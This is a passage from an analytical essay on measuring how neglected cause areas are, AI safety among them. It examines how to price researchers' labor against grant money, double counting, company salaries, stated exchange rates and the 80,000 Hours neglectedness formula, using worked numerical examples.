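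The figure of 250 may be too low, since the headcount covered only full-time safety teams at the companies. If the companies had 400 safety staff instead of 110, the corrected total at $1.28 million each would be $1.23 billion. The larger headcount adds more to the total than raising the price from $100,000 to $1.28 million did, so a better count of company staff would be at least as useful as a better price.

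Timing can cause double counting too. Suppose a foundation announces $900,000 to employ one researcher for three years. An estimator who records it all in the first year will find no money for that researcher in the second, may assume no grant supports them, and would then count them again at w. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) avoids this by trying to count money when organizations spend it. For one set of grants announced in 2015, it assumed that 37 percent of the spending fell in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years for a similar reason.

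Money can also be counted twice when no staff are involved. If one funder gives money to another to pass on, both may list the grant. AI Impacts counted such money only at the organization that spent it, but warned that regranting was common enough that it could have counted some money twice.

### Employment cost

A price has to do more than avoid double counting. It should also make R a good guide to what the next dollar or person would achieve. Full employment cost does this for donors under fairly simple assumptions. Suppose progress depends on how much research labor a field has, with V = k ln L, and a donation of c dollars pays for one more researcher for a year. A dollar buys 1/c of a researcher-year, and one more researcher-year adds k/L, so the dollar adds

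(1/c) × (k/L) = k / (cL).

The denominator is cL, the field's labor with everyone priced at c. It includes people at AI companies, whatever the companies pay them, because the donor cares about how much research already exists and how much more a dollar would buy. If donations fund some researchers and companies fund the rest, cL equals M + wLᵤ with w = c.

Pricing company staff at their actual pay can mislead. AI Impacts noted that several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised measured spending but may have had less effect on output. In its model, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI became about ten times as expensive. It acknowledged that the same person might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, perhaps because of better computing or colleagues. Without evidence of that, the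 hypothetical researcher should count as $300,000 if she joins the company's safety team and does the same work there.

If nonprofits raised pay without adding staff, c would rise and an extra dollar would do less good, so donors would be right to see the field as more crowded. But it would be no more crowded for someone deciding whether to join, because one more person would still add k/L. To track a field's growth over time, it is better to hold c fixed, as statisticians hold prices fixed when they measure economic growth.

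Using the same c for everyone also accounts for unpaid work. If researchers are valued at their actual pay, a field run entirely by volunteers counts as having no resources, and the neglectedness formula divides by zero. With c set at $300,000, ten full-time volunteers count as $3 million.

Strictly, c should be the cost of one more researcher, which can be far higher than the average cost. One leader's guesses implied that a general pay raise costs at least $3 million per extra hire. If that were typical, a donor who used $300,000 for c would overestimate the good a dollar does by a factor of ten. But nonprofits can grow in other ways, and some evidently fill posts at ordinary cost.

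If grants pay for the programs that train new researchers, that money is already in M, so including the cost of training in the price c would count it twice.

### Company pay

Forgone pay adds no research, although it resembles a hidden donation. If the AI company doubled its offer to $2.4 million and she turned that down too, counting forgone pay would raise the value of her year from $1.35 million to $2.55 million. She would still run the same experiments, and the easy problems in her field would be no closer to running out. With a hundred researchers like her, the company's higher offers would raise R by $120 million. A donor's $1.05 million, by contrast, could pay for three and a half more researchers like her.

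Large offers may still be evidence of skill. If companies compete to hire everyone in a field, that field has probably solved more of its easy problems than one with the same number of less skilled people. That is a reason to adjust for skill, but company pay is a poor measure of skill. Average staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary doubled in a year, and the staff can't have become twice as skilled in that time.

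Forgone pay better indicates how secure a field's resources are, because a nonprofit may not keep its researchers for long if they could all earn eight times as much elsewhere.

### The circularity of stated exchange rates

Donation equivalents measure value directly, which seems to be what an estimate of marginal value needs. Suppose two fields each have $100 million in grants, and 500 researchers whom the grants don't pay for. In field A, leaders say that one more researcher is worth $450,000 a year in donations. In field B, which badly lacks senior people, they say $1.3 million. If each estimator uses the leaders' figure as w, then

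R(A) = $100 million + 500 × $450,000 = $325 million

R(B) = $100 million + 500 × $1.3 million = $750 million.

Field B now looks more than twice as crowded as field A, though both have the same money and number of people. If a donated dollar does equal good in both, field B's next researcher would do nearly three times as much good as field A's. Using stated exchange rates as prices therefore makes a field look more crowded the more valuable its next researcher is.

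This happens because the estimator assumed the answer at the start. Oesterheld (2020) argues that measured totals of money or people matter only as proxies for the value of adding more. A stated exchange rate is already a judgment about that value. Someone who trusts that rate can use it to choose between donating to a field and working in it, without computing R.

An exchange rate can also be high because money is plentiful, and then it does make sense for donors to see a crowded field. But even a perfectly accurate rate can make R useless as a measure of people. If output is L^α × M^β, as in the earlier discussion of plentiful money, then E = (α/β) × (M/L). Using E as the price gives

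R = M + EL = M × (1 + α/β).

R does not depend on the number of researchers, because adding more lowers the exchange rate just enough to offset them. With equal exponents, R is twice the amount of money.

### Whether any unit will do

One reply is that the price doesn't matter as long as solvability uses the same unit. 80,000 Hours makes this point about weighting effort by how well directed it is, saying that any such measure should give roughly the same answer if the estimator applies it to both neglectedness and solvability.

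The reply is correct for small changes. Raising w makes R larger, so a 1 percent increase in resources is more money and solves more of the problem. Solvability goes up by the same factor as neglectedness goes down. When the price of each of the 1,100 FTEs rises from $100,000 to $1.28 million, the neglectedness score falls by 2.2 points. With constant returns, if doubling the smaller total would solve 1 percent of the problem, doubling the larger one would solve 12.8 percent. The solvability score would then rise by 2.2 points, from 4 to 6.2, and the sum of the scores wouldn't change.

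However, 80,000 Hours defines solvability by a doubling, which isn't a small change. A commenter under *against neglectedness* gives the example of a village where everyone receives $2,000 in cash. Each person gets 9 units of benefit out of a possible 15. Another $1,000 each would raise this to 12, and another $2,000 to 14, so doubling the cash solves 5/15, or a third, of the problem. The formula spreads this gain evenly over the doubling, so it predicts that an extra $1,000 adds 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, when the first $1,000 actually adds 3 and the second adds 2.

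The error grows with the price. Suppose progress on AI followed V = k ln(M + $100,000 × L), and two estimators who knew this used different prices with Todd's figures of $40 million and 430 people. Both imagined an increase made entirely in money.

| Price used | R | Progress from doubling R | Progress per extra $1 million | Same, based on a 1% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $83 million | 0.69k | 0.0084k | 0.0120k |
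| $1 million | $470 million | 1.90k | 0.0040k | 0.0117k |

Both estimators have been consistent, but one's estimate of the good done by an extra million dollars is twice the other's. If they had used a 1 percent increase instead of a doubling, their estimates would agree to within about 2 percent. Defenders of the formula under *against neglectedness* propose essentially this fix. They say that the formula suits additions that are small compared with what a field already has, and that the percentages should be read as elasticities (the percentage change in one thing for a small percentage change in another).

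It also has to be clear whether the increase is in money, people or both. In another comment there, someone from 80,000 Hours wondered about measuring effective resources as M^0.5 × L^0.5, so that money without people achieves little. If progress on AI were proportional to that, and w were $1 million, doubling R would mean adding $470 million. Spending all of it on things other than people would raise progress by 257 percent. Adding 470 people and no money would raise it by 45 percent, and doubling both money and people would raise it by 100 percent. Experts who estimate how much of a problem a doubling would solve may be assuming different mixes of money and people.

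In practice, the two factors often come from different sources. A researcher might take neglectedness from a headcount and solvability from an expert's impression of what twice as much work could do. If someone later revises the price of an FTE, the expert's answer probably won't change, so the sum of the scores moves by the full 2.2 points. People also quote spending totals alone to argue that a field is neglected, with no solvability score to offset the revision.

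### Keeping money and people apart

An estimator can avoid much of this by reporting money and people separately. Todd's table is more informative before the two are added together. Global health had 44 percent of the money and about 6 percent of the people, while AI had 10 percent of the money and 18 percent of the people. Dividing money by people gives $1.39 million per person in global poverty, $427,000 in biosecurity and $93,000 in AI, and none of these figures depends on w.

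*A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, an anonymous forum post, shows why the separation matters. In its example, work on malaria nets has 100 units of capital and 10 of labor, and work on carbon emissions has 30 of each. Output in both is 100 × L^0.5 × K^0.5, where L is labor and K is capital.

| Area | Capital | Labor | Output | Gain from one more unit of labor | Gain from one more unit of capital |
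|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 100 | 10 | 3,162 | 158 | 16 |
| Carbon emissions | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | 50 | 50 |

If money and labor are priced equally, malaria nets have 110 units of resources and carbon emissions have 60, so malaria looks more crowded. A donor who chose carbon emissions for that reason would do three times as much good as in malaria, but a worker who made the same choice would do only a third as much.

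The formula behind this example uses exponents instead of a price for labor, and nobody has measured those exponents either. With equal exponents, global poverty in Todd's table has about 20 percent more effective resources than AI. If the exponent on labor is above roughly 0.57 and the two exponents still add up to 1, AI has more.

A total in dollars also doesn't show how people and money differ in what they attract. As Todd pointed out in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues, a capable person who can't get money from one movement's donors may find it at another foundation or nonprofit and still do useful work. An extra $100,000 doesn't attract a capable person in the same way.

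Some questions require both numbers but not their sum. In 2021 Todd asked whether the movement had more money than its members could use, and illustrated the idea with partly made-up figures. If 30 percent of 7,500 people needed donor-funded jobs at $100,000 each, the jobs would cost $225 million a year. A fund of $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, leaving $775 million. Employment cost is the right price here because the question is how many salaries the money can cover. At $300,000 each, the jobs would cost $675 million and leave $325 million.

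Two numbers can't always rank two fields. If one has less money and fewer people than the other, it has fewer resources at any price. In Todd's table, scientific research had $22 million and 20 people, so it was smaller than AI whatever a person is worth. When one field has more money and the other more people, the estimator can report the price at which they are equal:

w* = (M₂ − M₁) / (L₁ − L₂).

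In Todd's table, AI and global poverty have equal resources if labor is priced at the $488,000 found earlier. AI had fewer of the movement's resources if labor is priced at the invented researcher's employment cost of $300,000, but more if it is priced at the company's $1.2 million offer. If grants already pay some of the people, L₁ and L₂ should count only those whom the grants don't cover. If grants paid half the people in each area, the price at which the two are equal would double to $976,000, and AI would have fewer resources at almost any nonprofit's employment cost.
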